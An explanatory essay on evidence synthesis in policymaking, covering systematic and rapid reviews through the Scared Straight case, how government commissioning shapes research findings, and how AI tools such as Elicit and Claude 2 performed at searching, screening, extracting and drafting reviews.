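# AI-assisted evidence synthesis and what counts as evidence in policymaking

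## What evidence synthesis is and how governments use it

Evidence synthesis means gathering the existing studies on a question and establishing what they show together. Ministries, health services and parliaments ask for syntheses, and the official, minister or body that requests and receives one is the commissioner. The practice grew with the idea of "evidence-based policy", which Britain's Labour government took up after 1997. The political scientist Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, puts the UK civil service's spending on policy research in the early 2000s at about £1.4 billion a year.

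An exhaustive evidence review takes 15 months on average, according to *Rapid Evidence Assessments*, a guide for commissioners by Breckon, Oliver and colleagues (2023). Even shortened reviews took enough money and time to hold up policy work, according to the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This has led to interest in AI-assisted synthesis, in which a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) does some or all of the searching, selecting, extracting, appraising or writing. In 2023 Breckon and colleagues still recommended machine learning mainly for the early steps, such as finding studies. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting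 policy, and see a place for language models in all four. Whether it is safe to speed up a review depends on what the slow steps were for.

### How reviewers make a systematic review

A systematic review is a synthesis whose authors decide in advance how they will search for, select, appraise and combine studies. For example, American officials have faced the question of whether organised prison visits keep teenagers out of crime since the 1970s, when inmates serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving young visitors an aggressive account of prison life. *Scared Straight*, a television documentary about the programme, reported in 1979 that 16 of 17 delinquents (94%) had stayed within the law for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the idea.

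*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) is a systematic review first published in 2002 through the Campbell Collaboration, an international network for reviews of social policy. The 2013 version extends the search for studies to December 2011.

Such a review starts from a protocol, a written plan that sets out its question, search, inclusion rules and outcomes. Reviewers write it before they know the results, because someone who has seen the findings can adjust the rules, perhaps without noticing, until the studies they prefer qualify. Petrosino and colleagues declared a possible conflict of interest, because two of them had earlier published an article that reported harm from these programmes. They argued that explicit methods made them less likely to simply repeat that finding.

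Their inclusion rules admitted a study only if its main component was a prison visit, its participants included people aged 17 or younger, and it measured later offending. The study also had to assign participants at random, or by a method close to chance such as taking every other case, and compare them with a group that received nothing. The documentary met neither of these last two requirements.

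The next step is to search for studies. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so a reviewer who reads only journals sees a sample tilted towards success. To counter this publication bias, the reviewers ran structured searches of 29 electronic databases. They also drew on an earlier search for crime experiments in which Petrosino had gone through 29 journals by hand and written to more than 200 researchers and 100 research centres.

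Reviewers then screen the studies by reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, and keep those that meet the rules. In this case, nine trials did. The reviewers extract the figures they need from each trial, here the number of people in each group who offended again, and assess how well the researchers ran it. Finally, they combine the results, either in words or in a meta-analysis, which pools the figures from several studies statistically.

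Cochrane, the best-known producer of health reviews, published a parallel version as *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*. With two methodologically weak trials left out, the odds ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). An odds ratio above 1 means that the visitors did worse. If 30 of every 100 teenagers who never visit a prison go on to offend, their odds of offending are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 0.72 for visitors, which is about 42 in every 100. The two ends of the interval correspond to 32 and 53. The interval is wide because the sample is modest (Cochrane's summary counts 946 teenagers, nearly all male), but all of it is above 1, which indicates harm.

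### What a rapid evidence review leaves out

A rapid evidence review is a shortened synthesis for a decision with a deadline. British departments usually call it a rapid evidence assessment. Breckon and colleagues give three to six months as a rule of thumb, but the McMaster Health Forum in Canada delivers syntheses in 10 or 30 working days and has taken as few as three. A team that works quickly but keeps every step of a systematic review has still made a systematic review, not a rapid one in the technical sense.

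*Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) keeps the protocol of a full systematic review but trims most of the later steps. Reviewers may search as few as two databases and should follow no more than seven outcomes. One person extracts the data, and a second checks the figures on which the conclusion depends. In screening, two people independently read about a fifth of the records, and if they agree closely (a kappa of 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement), one person reads the rest. Garritty and colleagues acknowledge that the one-fifth figure is based on experience rather than a study, and they label most of their 24 recommendations as expert opinion. They also draw on an evaluation of 128 rapid reviews, which found that many reviewers skipped some of the recommended steps, such as having a colleague check the search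 terms.

Which shortcuts a team takes can matter more than how many. Suppose a state official in 2002 had a month to answer the question about prison visits. Two of the shortcuts that Breckon and colleagues list are to search only the last five years and to ignore grey literature, meaning reports that never appeared in a journal or from a commercial publisher. The newest of the nine trials dates from 1992, so the date limit alone would have excluded them all. The official might well still have found the documentary's 1999 sequel, which reported that 10 of 12 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months, again with no comparison group. Another shortcut in the same guide is to look first for existing reviews. With that one, the official could have found a 1997 University of Maryland review of more than 500 evaluations of crime prevention, which listed *Scared Straight* among the programmes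 that do not work.

Both reviews would have taken about a month, and their summaries might have looked equally confident. Only the line about dates in the methods section would have revealed the first one's weakness. Both guides therefore require reviewers to report every shortcut and how it may have weakened the review.

The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, describes a spectrum from literature reviews, whose authors may choose what to read, through rapid reviews, up to systematic reviews. A scoping review charts the concepts, kinds of study and gaps in a field. An evidence map shows similar information as a grid, so readers can see where studies cluster and where there are none. Both are good for planning, but neither shows whether a policy works.

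### Which studies rank highest, and for which questions

Reviewers who want to know the effect of a policy usually rank studies by their design. Garritty and colleagues give the common order, which starts with a well-conducted systematic review if one exists, followed by randomised controlled trials, then non-randomised studies if there are no good trials or time allows. Expert opinion without data usually comes last. Trials rank high because chance decides who takes part, so the two groups should differ only in the programme. The 1979 documentary had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell whether most of those 17 teenagers would have kept out of trouble for three months anyway. A criminologist's randomised trial of the same New Jersey programme, published in 1982, showed no benefit, and participants were more likely to be arrested.

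The main objection to this ranking is that the best evidence depends on the question. Breckon and colleagues point out that reviews can also address how common a problem is, what causes it or how people experience a service. They add that trials may be hard to find outside clinical medicine, so putting trials first can leave a reviewer of social policy with very little evidence. An official who wants to know how many schools already run prison tours needs a survey, and interviews would explain better than a trial why teenagers do worse after a tour.

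Even questions of effect are difficult, because a trial shows what a programme did to the people in it, while a legislator wants to know what a programme will do to other people, later and somewhere else. All nine prison trials took place in the United States, and the last was two decades old by the time of the final update. Some programmes had meanwhile replaced confrontation with something closer to a lesson. Petrosino and colleagues concede that past research cannot guarantee how a future programme will turn out, but they place the burden of proof on the agencies and argue that any that still permit such visits must evaluate them rigorously. That seems right where the trials point towards harm. The objection is a good reason to match the study to the question, but it does not support the 94% figure, which was presented as an answer to a question of effect and could not answer it.

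### What governments do with research

A sound review may also fail to change policy. In 2003, a year after the Campbell review first appeared, the governor of Illinois signed a law that required Chicago's public schools to identify pupils at risk of committing crimes and give them tours of state prison. One of the review's nine trials had taken place in Illinois in 1979 and had already cast doubt on such visits.

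Carol Weiss, who had spent years working with the US government on social research, would not have been surprised. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, separated seven things that people have in mind when they talk of policymakers using research, which AcaWiki's summary of the article sets out in turn:

- Knowledge-driven: a discovery leads to applications by its own momentum. Weiss thought this rare in social science.
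- Problem-solving: officials face a decision and find or commission research to settle it.
- Interactive: researchers are one party among many, alongside journalists, planners and interest groups, all trying to make sense of a problem.
- Political: positions have hardened, and each side takes up whatever research helps it.
- Tactical: the findings hardly matter, as when an agency deflects criticism by pointing to a study under way.
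- Enlightenment: concepts from research seep into public thinking over the years and change how people see an issue.
- Intellectual enterprise: research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time and influence each other.

Most guidance on commissioning assumes the problem-solving meaning. Weiss called the hopes attached to it "wildly optimistic", because it requires a well-defined decision, clear findings that arrive while the decision is open, and no strong political interest against them. Davies and Nutley (2015) were still objecting to the same assumption 36 years later in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*. Enlightenment can also mislead, since a wrong generalisation can spread by the same route as a right one.

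*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) asks why governments keep paying for research if politics so often overrides it. Boswell answers that research has three functions. Instrumental use means using research to decide what to do. Legitimising use means using it to show that an institution is competent and its decisions well founded, whatever the findings. Substantiating use means using it to support a position the institution already holds. Boswell also gives signs an observer can use to tell these functions apart.

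| Use | How research topics relate to policy | Decision-makers' interest in the findings | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | They follow the institution's performance targets | Intensive | No obvious interest in it |
| Legitimising | Loosely | Slight, with weak ties to the research unit | Wide |
| Substantiating | They follow the lines of political dispute | Some, mostly in what helps the case | Selective, aimed at the policymakers who matter |

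Deworming is an example of instrumental use that relied on too little research. As Breckon and colleagues recount, a landmark 2004 study concluded that deworming tablets could improve health and school outcomes, and many governments and donors pushed for mass treatment as a result. In 2017, a Campbell review of 52 studies found that mass deworming had, on average, little or no effect on school attendance or achievement.

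Boswell's example of legitimising use is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research on immigration and asylum. The network's stated purpose was instrumental, but its study of reception systems for asylum seekers came out after the relevant directive was already in force, and few Commission staff outside the network knew its work. Meanwhile, the Commission posted glossy brochures about the network to members of the European Parliament. Boswell chose this case because it was likely to show symbolic uses of research, and drew on nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three observed meetings and a set of documents. The case shows that legitimising use happens, but not how common it is.

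One example of substantiating use comes from the Dutch justice ministry. *Policy research under pressure*, an account of the ministry's in-house research centre, describes a press release announcing that a new approach to serious crime had lowered reoffending. The researchers had found no correlation between the two, let alone a causal link. A ministry official openly described selective use, which means citing only the findings that suit a position. The official explained that in a presentation, you show the findings that support your conclusion and not the others.

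These motives affect how much care a review receives. A commissioner who plans to act on a review has a reason to check it, since a wrong answer could make the policy fail. One who only wants to appear diligent has much less reason to check, and AI makes that appearance easier to achieve.

### Three senses in which evidence counts

People who argue over whether something "counts as evidence" often mean different things. They may mean that it meets a rule, such as a review's inclusion criteria or a statutory evidence standard (a legal requirement that a programme or decision rest on evidence of a stated kind). They may also mean that decision-makers rely on it, or that it has survived a challenge from a better study, a hostile expert or a court.

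The prison visits show how much these three senses of "evidence" can differ. The 94% figure would fail any serious rule of admission, and it did not hold up when researchers ran a trial, yet it helped to launch programmes in more than 30 jurisdictions. The Campbell review applied strict rules, and its conclusion held up after an updated search and a reanalysis without the weaker trials, but Illinois passed a law that went against it. An official who reports that a bill "has evidence behind it" may be right in one sense and wrong in the other two, so it helps for legislators to ask which is meant.

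### From question to law

Between a commissioner's question and a law in force there are eight points at which someone can stop weak evidence.

1. The commission. The commissioner words the question and sets the terms and the deadline. "How should schools run prison visits?" already takes for granted that the visits help, and a colleague can object before any work begins.
2. The making of the review. Reviewers search, select and extract, with or without AI. Anyone who holds the protocol can compare it with the finished review and look for departures, or for limits as damaging as the five-year cut-off.
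3. The conclusion. A tester can set the review's answer beside that of a careful, independent review of the same question. A rapid review that found prison visits beneficial would fail at once.
4. The sources. A checker confirms that each study exists and reports what the review attributes to it. With AI-assisted synthesis this includes looking for fabricated citations, references to works that do not exist or do not exist as described.
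5. The rating. Reviewers judge the certainty of evidence, meaning how far readers can trust a body of studies to show the true effect, and ask whether the studies fit the people and place that the law would cover.
6. The choice. Officials and ministers decide which reviews to put forward and which findings to quote. If a minister holds three reviews and cites the favourable one, only somebody who knows of the other two can object.
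7. The bill. In many countries the government publishes an impact assessment, the official document that sets out the expected effects of a proposed law and the evidence for them. Legislators can question it, and can commission a synthesis of their own to do so.
8. The law in force. Opponents may be able to challenge the evidence in court, and evaluators can measure what the law does. In Illinois, after 2003, this was the only point left.

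## Commissioning a review: how the question and the contract shape the answer

A commissioner shapes a review before any reviewer has searched for a study, by deciding to ask, wording the question, setting the scope and deadline, and picking a supplier. Later the commissioner comments on drafts and decides when to publish the result. At any of these points, an official can push for a particular answer, or bias the answer by accident while only trying to get the job done on time.

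Nearly all the research on how commissioning shapes findings concerns evaluations, which measure what a particular policy achieved, rather than reviews of existing studies. The same departments commission both, through similar contracts, so the lessons probably apply to reviews too. The main difference is that officials can press an evaluator about how to collect data, whereas they would press a reviewer about which studies to include.

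### Whether to ask at all

Officials who fear what an evaluation will find can choose not to commission one. The National Audit Office audits British public spending for Parliament. Its report *Evaluation in government* (2013) lists worry about "unhelpful" conclusions, short electoral cycles and a lack of skills among the reasons departments evaluate too little. In the months after the change of government in May 2010, four departments cancelled or curtailed 25 evaluations. Eleven were already running, and stopping those saved more than £3 million. Money was short, so the cancellations do not prove that anyone feared the results.

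*Evaluation under contract* reports a survey of academics who had done research for the British government since 2005. The LSE GV314 Group, made up of an undergraduate class at the London School of Economics and its professor, Edward Page, interviewed 22 researchers, then sent a questionnaire to 357 and received 204 replies (57%). When asked whether government often takes the risk of commissioning research that might expose shortcomings, 49% of respondents said no and 31% said yes.

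The group also coded 215 published reports. About 70% dealt with pilots or with policies less than three years old, so departments were mostly evaluating recent work rather than their predecessors' failures. The group concluded that officials choose topics cautiously but do not rig the choice. Many large programmes have to include an evaluation anyway, as part of their agreement with the Treasury.

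Many policies still start without a good plan for finding out whether they work. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) reports that 34% of Britain's major government projects had a good evaluation plan in April 2025. The remaining projects had a combined lifetime cost of £456 billion. The 34% is an improvement on the 8% with robust plans in an earlier audit, cited in What Works Growth's *Evaluation and the Green Book Review*.

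### The wording of the question

In the GV314 survey, how a project's questions were set mattered more than anything officials did later. The department set precise research questions in 45% of projects, left them to the researchers in 27%, and wrote them with the researchers in 26%. Reports supported the policy in 23% of projects where researchers set the questions, 50% where the department did, and 57% where both did. The link between researchers setting the questions and less supportive reports was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). One interviewee's team heard at the outset that the report was meant to show that the programme was cost-effective.

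The survey does not prove that the wording caused the difference, because officials may write detailed questions for programmes they have good reason to expect will succeed and leave the brief open when they know little. A supportive report may also be correct, and the researchers judged for themselves whether their reports were supportive.

A department that pays for research also has a right to ask about its own problems. *Policy research under pressure* relies on a Dutch code of conduct that lets officials influence the topic and the question but not the method or the conclusions. A reader commenting on Page's short account of the survey went further, complaining that academics commonly accept a commissioner's question and then pursue their own agenda. The difficulty is that, according to the British figures, officials have the most influence where the Dutch code permits it.

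It therefore helps to ask whether a question allows an answer the department would dislike. Reviewers would turn to teachers' accounts and programme handbooks to answer "How can schools get the most out of prison visits?", but to the nine trials to answer "What do prison visits do to later offending?" Both questions are relevant to the policy, but only the second could reveal that the visits increase crime.

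### Scope and method

The scope determines which comparisons a study can make. One GV314 respondent ran an experiment in which the department would not allow a comparison with a realistic control group. Another said civil servants replaced the whole sample of case studies, which made it more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy.

For its 2013 report, the National Audit Office asked a team at the London School of Economics to grade a selection of British evaluations on the five-point Maryland Scale. Level 1 means that the evaluators looked only at people in the programme, after it ended. Studies at level 3 or above compare participants with a similar group that did not receive the programme, and level 5 means random assignment. The auditors count 34 evaluations. Six of the 9 on education and 8 of the 10 on the labour market reached level 3, but none of the 14 on business support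 and local regeneration did. What Works Growth's *Evaluation in Government*, a post by one of the team, counts 35 and differs by one on the labour market.

The auditors also noticed that some of the weakest designs came with the boldest claims. One cluster of reports at levels 1 and 2 described clear benefits with few caveats, while a cluster at levels 4 and 5 reported smaller or more doubtful ones. The sample is small, and the auditors present this only as an indication. But it makes sense, because an evaluator with no comparison group can repeat the mistake made in the 1979 documentary. Regeneration is harder to evaluate than a training course, but the auditors thought that departments could often have done better cheaply, for instance by introducing a policy in some areas before others.

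A review's inclusion rules also shape its answer. A commissioner who admits studies without comparison groups, or who asks about participants' satisfaction instead of results, makes a favourable answer more likely. Limits that sound neutral can have a similar effect. The five-year cut-off would have excluded all nine prison-visit trials, and a British official who asked only for UK studies would have excluded them too.

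### Deadline, price and supplier

For *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2020) interviewed nine people who commission evaluations and ten who bid for the work, mostly around one UK department. Approval took so long, and budgets expired so soon, that an evaluation often had to fit within a single financial year. Policy teams frequently "bolted on" an evaluation after they had fixed the policy's design, or even after delivery had begun. By then the choice of method depended on what data existed.

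The bidding process narrowed the choice further. Procurement staff kept commissioners and bidders apart to make the competition fair, and the department normally did not disclose its budget, so bidders had to guess what it wanted and what it would pay. If price carried more than 30% to 50% of the marks, they made cautious bids. Assessors also tended to reward quantities they could count, such as the number of survey respondents. The equivalent for a review might be the number of papers screened, which AI can easily increase.

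In the GV314 survey, 47% of researchers agreed that keeping costs down plays too large a role in what government commissions, and 23% disagreed. The group cites research on English health policy by Salisbury and colleagues, who found that tight budgets and timetables left evaluators relying on service providers' comments and general measures of satisfaction. Such material tends to make a policy look better than a controlled comparison would, even when everyone acts in good faith. But late findings are also a problem. In the National Audit Office's survey of government analysts, 34% of those most involved in evaluation called lateness a major barrier to using findings, which is a strong argument for faster reviews.

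The choice of supplier seems to matter less than one might expect. The GV314 Group found that 62% of the reports it coded by government's own researchers were positive about the policy, compared with 58% of those by private consultants and 52% of those by university academics. A sceptic would predict this order, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

### Steering the work and the draft

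Most British academics felt little interference while the research was under way. In the GV314 survey, 73% judged the amount of contact with officials about right and 17% thought there was too much. But just over half of respondents reported that officials had asked for substantial changes to the draft, meaning ones that affected how readers would interpret or weigh the findings. Of the 89 researchers who received such requests, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused.

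One researcher described an official who demanded a particular set of figures against the research team's advice, expecting them to make the programme look better. When they did not, the department's project team emailed and phoned four or five times a day to get them taken out. The figures were removed from the executive summary.

Yet these requests seem to have had little effect on the verdicts. Reports supported the policy in 46% of cases where officials asked for no changes, in 52% where the two sides compromised, and in only two of the 13 cases where the researcher made every requested change. None of these differences is statistically significant. Respondents typically accepted changes to wording but not to substance. Page said in Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* (2013) that officials were "trying it on", and he saw no great harm in an academic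 softening a harsh comment.

Page offers two explanations for the researchers' resistance. The first is that academic careers depend on a reputation for independence, so a researcher who gives a department the conclusion it wants puts their career at risk. The second is that departments employ research managers, who mediate between academics and policy officials or ministers. Respondents often described these managers as allies who defended the integrity of the research against colleagues responsible for the policy. Only 4% of respondents thought that ministers would act on evidence that contradicted their own views.

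The main weakness of this finding is that it relies on academics' accounts of their own behaviour, and they have an interest in appearing to stand firm. Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that this matters. In December 2017 a television programme reported that senior justice ministry officials had interfered with research on the ministry's soft drugs policy. The WODC, the ministry's in-house but formally independent research centre, had allegedly altered unwelcome conclusions and reworded research questions at the officials' request. The minister ordered an inquiry, which interviewed researchers and officials, read several hundred emails and surveyed 673 people.

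In that survey, 29% of the centre's own researchers reported unwanted influence in the past two years, and 23% of outside researchers described similar experiences. Of the centre's researchers, 61% said they had refused to change their reports. Only 3% said they had changed results for policy reasons, but 9% of outside researchers and 10% of former members of supervisory committees had seen the centre's staff do so. These figures are not directly comparable, because several people can witness the same incident, but the gap is a reason to trust the self-reports somewhat less.

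The ministry's protocol forbade officials to give "direct orders" about the research, but they rarely needed such orders because they could suggest changes for "methodological reasons", or a senior director could invite a junior researcher in for a talk. Each study also had a supervisory committee, usually chaired by a professor, but some of the pressure came before the committee first met or after it had finished. One former member recalled officials saying openly that certain results were "not opportune" at the moment.

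Vaganay (2016), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations*, read the finished reports instead of asking the people who wrote them. From 233 evaluations of British pilot schemes from 1997 to 2010, Vaganay selected the 13 that had a proper comparison group and found no significant effect on the main outcome. These are the cases where a department would most welcome generous wording. Vaganay then checked them for seven kinds of spin that medical researchers had catalogued.

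All 13 evaluations used at least one questionable practice. Twelve contained doubtful analyses of subgroups, which give evaluators many chances to find a benefit somewhere. Seven had an executive summary that presented the result too favourably, and in five of those the spin was severe. A report on restorative justice made the eleventh outcome in its results section the headline of its summary. The evaluation of Pathways to Work, a scheme for people claiming incapacity benefit, counted a p-value of 0.09 as significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05. It justified this by the small size of its survey, but the survey covered 3,291 people. The tender for that evaluation had given officials the right to approve questionnaires, analysis formats and draft reports.

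Vaganay's study is small and doesn't include evaluations that government did not pay for as a comparison. It also doesn't show who introduced the spin. Evaluations of pilots announced by more senior ministers contained slightly less spin (a correlation of −0.31), which hardly suggests pressure from senior ministers.

Both Page and Vaganay could be right. Page's group compared researchers whom officials pressured with those they left alone, and found little difference in their verdicts. If evaluators soften bad news without being asked, perhaps because they hope for another contract, both groups would do it and the comparison would miss it. The GV314 Group looked for this kind of docility and found little sign of it, but its test was indirect. The 13 reports do show that outside researchers can deliver unwelcome findings, and six of the summaries did so without spin.

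### Publication

A department that has failed to influence a report can still delay or withhold its publication. Government guidance in 2013 called for publication within 12 weeks of the final draft, but only 45% of the evaluation analysts surveyed by the National Audit Office said that this kind of report always reached their department's website. In 2011 and 2012, one department released 11 reports that it had left unpublished under the previous government. They had cost up to £1.1 million, and the oldest had been commissioned in 2003.

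*Missing evidence*, an inquiry by the retired appeal court judge Sedley, found that the UK government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research for policy without knowing how many studies it had commissioned or published. The inquiry found no recent case of indefinite suppression but many delays for political reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016). In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter interprets the inquiry's findings as evidence of careless record-keeping more than deliberate suppression.

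Some failures to publish are hard to explain as carelessness. In September 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions received a report from NatCen, an independent research institute, on how disabled people use their benefits. A year later the secretary of state told a parliamentary committee that the department had no plans to publish it. In January 2022 the committee's chair, Timms, ordered NatCen itself to hand over the text (Timms, 2022), and the committee published it three weeks later. Timms called this a "highly unusual step", as quoted in Civil Service World's *MPs to forcibly publish report on benefits system after ‘repeated obstruction’*.

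A whistleblower alleged that the department asked NatCen to cut references to claimants' "unmet needs" from the first draft. The ICO's *Decision Notice* (2023), a ruling by Britain's freedom of information regulator, allowed the department to withhold that draft, so the allegation remains untested. For two years, the Home Office likewise withheld an internal history of the Windrush scandal, in which officials had treated legal residents from the Caribbean as illegal immigrants. Civil Service World reported that a tribunal judge ordered the history's release.

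### When the policy team prompts the tool itself

In all these cases, someone other than the policy team did the research. A policy team can now give its question to a language model and have a draft review within hours. None of these studies observed a team working that way, so we can only infer how this affects the pressures described above.

Neither of Page's restraints would apply automatically, because a language model has no academic career to protect and, without a contract, there may be no research manager. Page wrote that if academics had no reason to guard their integrity there would be "serious concern for the value of commissioned research". Page also wrote that pressure would probably be far stronger without the managers. The team would also have sole control of the question, where the survey found the strongest effect.

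Using a model would also make it easier for officials to steer a draft. The official who wanted the figures removed had to badger a researcher who could refuse and who later told the story. With a model, the same official could ask for a new summary, or run the review again and keep the version they preferred, without anyone else having to know. There would also be no supplier whom a select committee could order to hand over a copy. The MPs obtained the benefits report because NatCen still had it.

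One reply is that departments still have their internal analysts. British departments employ trained social researchers who work to a professional code. The Dutch centre's staff, who worked inside the ministry, reported only slightly more pressure than outside researchers did, and most said they resisted it. Many quick briefings also never involved a university team. For those, an AI-assisted synthesis may replace an afternoon of searching by the same officials, in which case the department loses no check.

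This reply holds wherever an analyst sees the work. Commissioning an outside study usually involves a research manager and a procurement officer, because the department is spending money. A prompt costs almost nothing, so nobody else is involved unless a rule requires it. Such rules have to be well known to have any effect, and only 24% of the Dutch researchers had been fully aware of what their protocol contained before the scandal broke. The danger is therefore greatest when a policy team writes the prompt, edits the result and sends it to the minister, and nobody else has read the question.

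### Signs of a loaded commission

Most of these signs have an innocent explanation, so one alone proves little. If several appear together, an official or legislator has good reason to ask for the documents in the middle column.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The question assumes that the policy works | The commissioning letter, tender or prompt | Ministers have already decided and want advice on delivery |
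| Limits on date, country or type of study remove the strongest research | The inclusion rules, next to those of an earlier review | Older or foreign studies may not apply |
| Satisfaction or take-up stands in for results | The list of outcomes | Nobody has measured the results yet |
| The headline finding concerns a subgroup or a minor outcome | The summary, next to the full results | The protocol named that group or outcome in advance |
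| The policy team approved the drafts and no analyst signed them off | The contract terms and the sign-off record | The department is small |
| The review appeared long after the team finished it, or after the decision | The delivery and publication dates | Poor record-keeping or staff turnover |
| Nobody can produce the earlier drafts, or the prompts if the team used AI | The department's files | The team did not know that it should keep them |

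## Producing a review with AI: the steps and the time saved

British departments and their contractors have tried three kinds of AI tool for reviews. General chatbots such as ChatGPT respond to whatever a user types. Research assistants such as Elicit and Consensus search academic papers and summarise them. Pipelines run the steps of a review in sequence, starting from a single question. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, is developing a pipeline called Policy Atlas for policymakers.

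Officials have to choose between such arrangements themselves. Turobov and Coyle, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analysed 63 United Nations texts using a model in four ways and found no technical criterion for picking one, according to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*. Choosing means weighing speed and cost against depth and oversight, so whoever is accountable for the result should decide.

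### From a question to a set of studies

Scoping means finding out how much research exists and narrowing a broad request to a question that reviewers can answer. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, describe how they do this in a review programme funded by England's health department. The researchers and the policy team agree on broad limits, and a specialist runs a wide search in a few databases. A language model then labels each record from a given list of categories, such as topic, population and type of study. This produces an evidence map in days or weeks instead of months.

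The two sides still have to decide which part of the map deserves a full review. Hollands and colleagues worry that a faster map may leave less time for that discussion, and that its errors will carry over into the review. They cite the RAISE guidance, which allows a map of unproven accuracy for exploratory purposes only. An official who saw no prison-visit trials after 1992 on such a map would need a new search before announcing a gap in the research.

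To search for papers, the user enters a question and any limits, and the tool returns a list. The Department for Business and Trade's prototype suggests themes and a structure for the review, searches the open index OpenAlex and returns a table of papers with links. Users can restrict the results to open-access papers. The prototype also removes duplicates and any paper without a title or an abstract. Government reports often lack a proper abstract, so this filter could remove much of the grey literature without anyone intending it.

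A person therefore has to choose and record the databases and search limits. Policy Atlas partly solves the grey literature problem by also searching Overton, an index of more than 20 million policy documents. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of these tools, Elicit's results have varied when researchers repeated the same search. The evaluations also found that a larger share of Elicit's results were relevant than in a conventional search, but that Elicit missed more of the relevant studies.

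In screening, the model receives the inclusion rules and a record, and decides whether to include it. Hollands and colleagues suggest that one researcher first screens at least 100 records by hand, discussing doubtful ones with a colleague. The model then screens the same records, and if it rarely rejects a study that the researchers accepted, it screens the rest alone. People have to decide how many missed studies they will tolerate, and whether the model does equally well on every kind of study. A good overall score can hide poor results on papers from another discipline that use different words for the same thing.

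A benchmark of 100 records is also a weak test if few of them are relevant. With only five relevant records, for example, a model that misses 20% of relevant studies would still find all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and would then screen thousands of records unsupervised. The team can guard against this by adding known relevant studies until the benchmark contains a few dozen of them.

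### From studies to a draft

For extraction, the model receives the full text of a study and a list of fields, such as the sample size and the main result, and returns a filled-in table. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took about 27 seconds per study. With a person checking the output, each study took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. Nearly all the remaining time was therefore spent on checking, which a team under pressure could skip and still have a table that looked the same.

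The checker has to look in places that are easy to miss. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the model Claude 2 reported that a study did not cover the UK. The study did cover the UK, but the paper mentioned this only in a footnote.

Extraction also depends on having the whole paper. Many tools' terms let the supplier reuse what customers upload, and some make the customer liable for legal costs if an upload breaches copyright. A department may therefore forbid uploads, and a pipeline may have access only to the abstract of a paywalled paper. Vaganay's study of British evaluations found that a summary can be more favourable than the results it describes. A model that receives only the summary cannot compare the two.

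Appraisal means judging how much weight each study deserves. Nesta first had a model award each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the model had reached them, according to Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*. The model now uses each document's title and abstract to assign it to a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score, with a deduction for small samples in studies of cause and effect.

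This is easier to follow, but it rates the type of study and not how well the researchers carried it out, so a person still has to read the methods. Under such rules, the nine prison-visit trials would all score about the same, including the two that Cochrane's reviewers left out of their calculation as too weak.

For synthesis, the model receives the extracted findings and returns common themes. Egan and colleagues found that Claude 2 did well with one paper at a time but made subtle errors when they asked it what many summaries had in common. Whoever runs the review has to decide whether the studies are similar enough to combine and work out why they disagree.

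The model drafts the review from notes and a specified format. One reader of the AI-assisted draft in the same trial compared it to an "undergrad essay". Others said they were more comfortable with the review written without AI, because its author could explain every decision. Anyone who drafts a review with AI needs to be able to do the same, and to work out what the findings mean for a particular department, given its budget and politics.

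### A researcher with AI and a researcher without

The trial that Egan and colleagues describe ran from January to March 2024. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the UK Cabinet Office, carried it out with the culture and science departments. Two junior researchers, each with about two years at the firm, separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had the same brief, inclusion rules, high-level search terms and templates. One worked by hand, mainly with Google and Google Scholar. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the writing.

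| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. The first draft took 36% less time (63.5 hours instead of 99.5), but senior staff and the two departments thought it was weaker, and revising it took almost 50% longer. A policy team that submitted the first draft without revising it would have saved the full 36%, but with a weaker text.

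With AI, some work also moved from finding papers to selecting them. The researcher without AI opened many papers to judge their relevance, which made finding them slower but selecting them quicker. The researcher with AI relied on the tools' summaries at first and had to look more closely later. That researcher also had a shorter longlist, with 35 papers against 77. On the other hand, the AI-assisted hours include four spent comparing tools, which would not recur in a second review.

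Finally, the team gave ChatGPT 4 a 350-word briefing and asked it to go straight to conclusions. The result was sensible but too general to act on. Its sources dated from 2000, 2005, 2009 and 2015, although the briefing concerned technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

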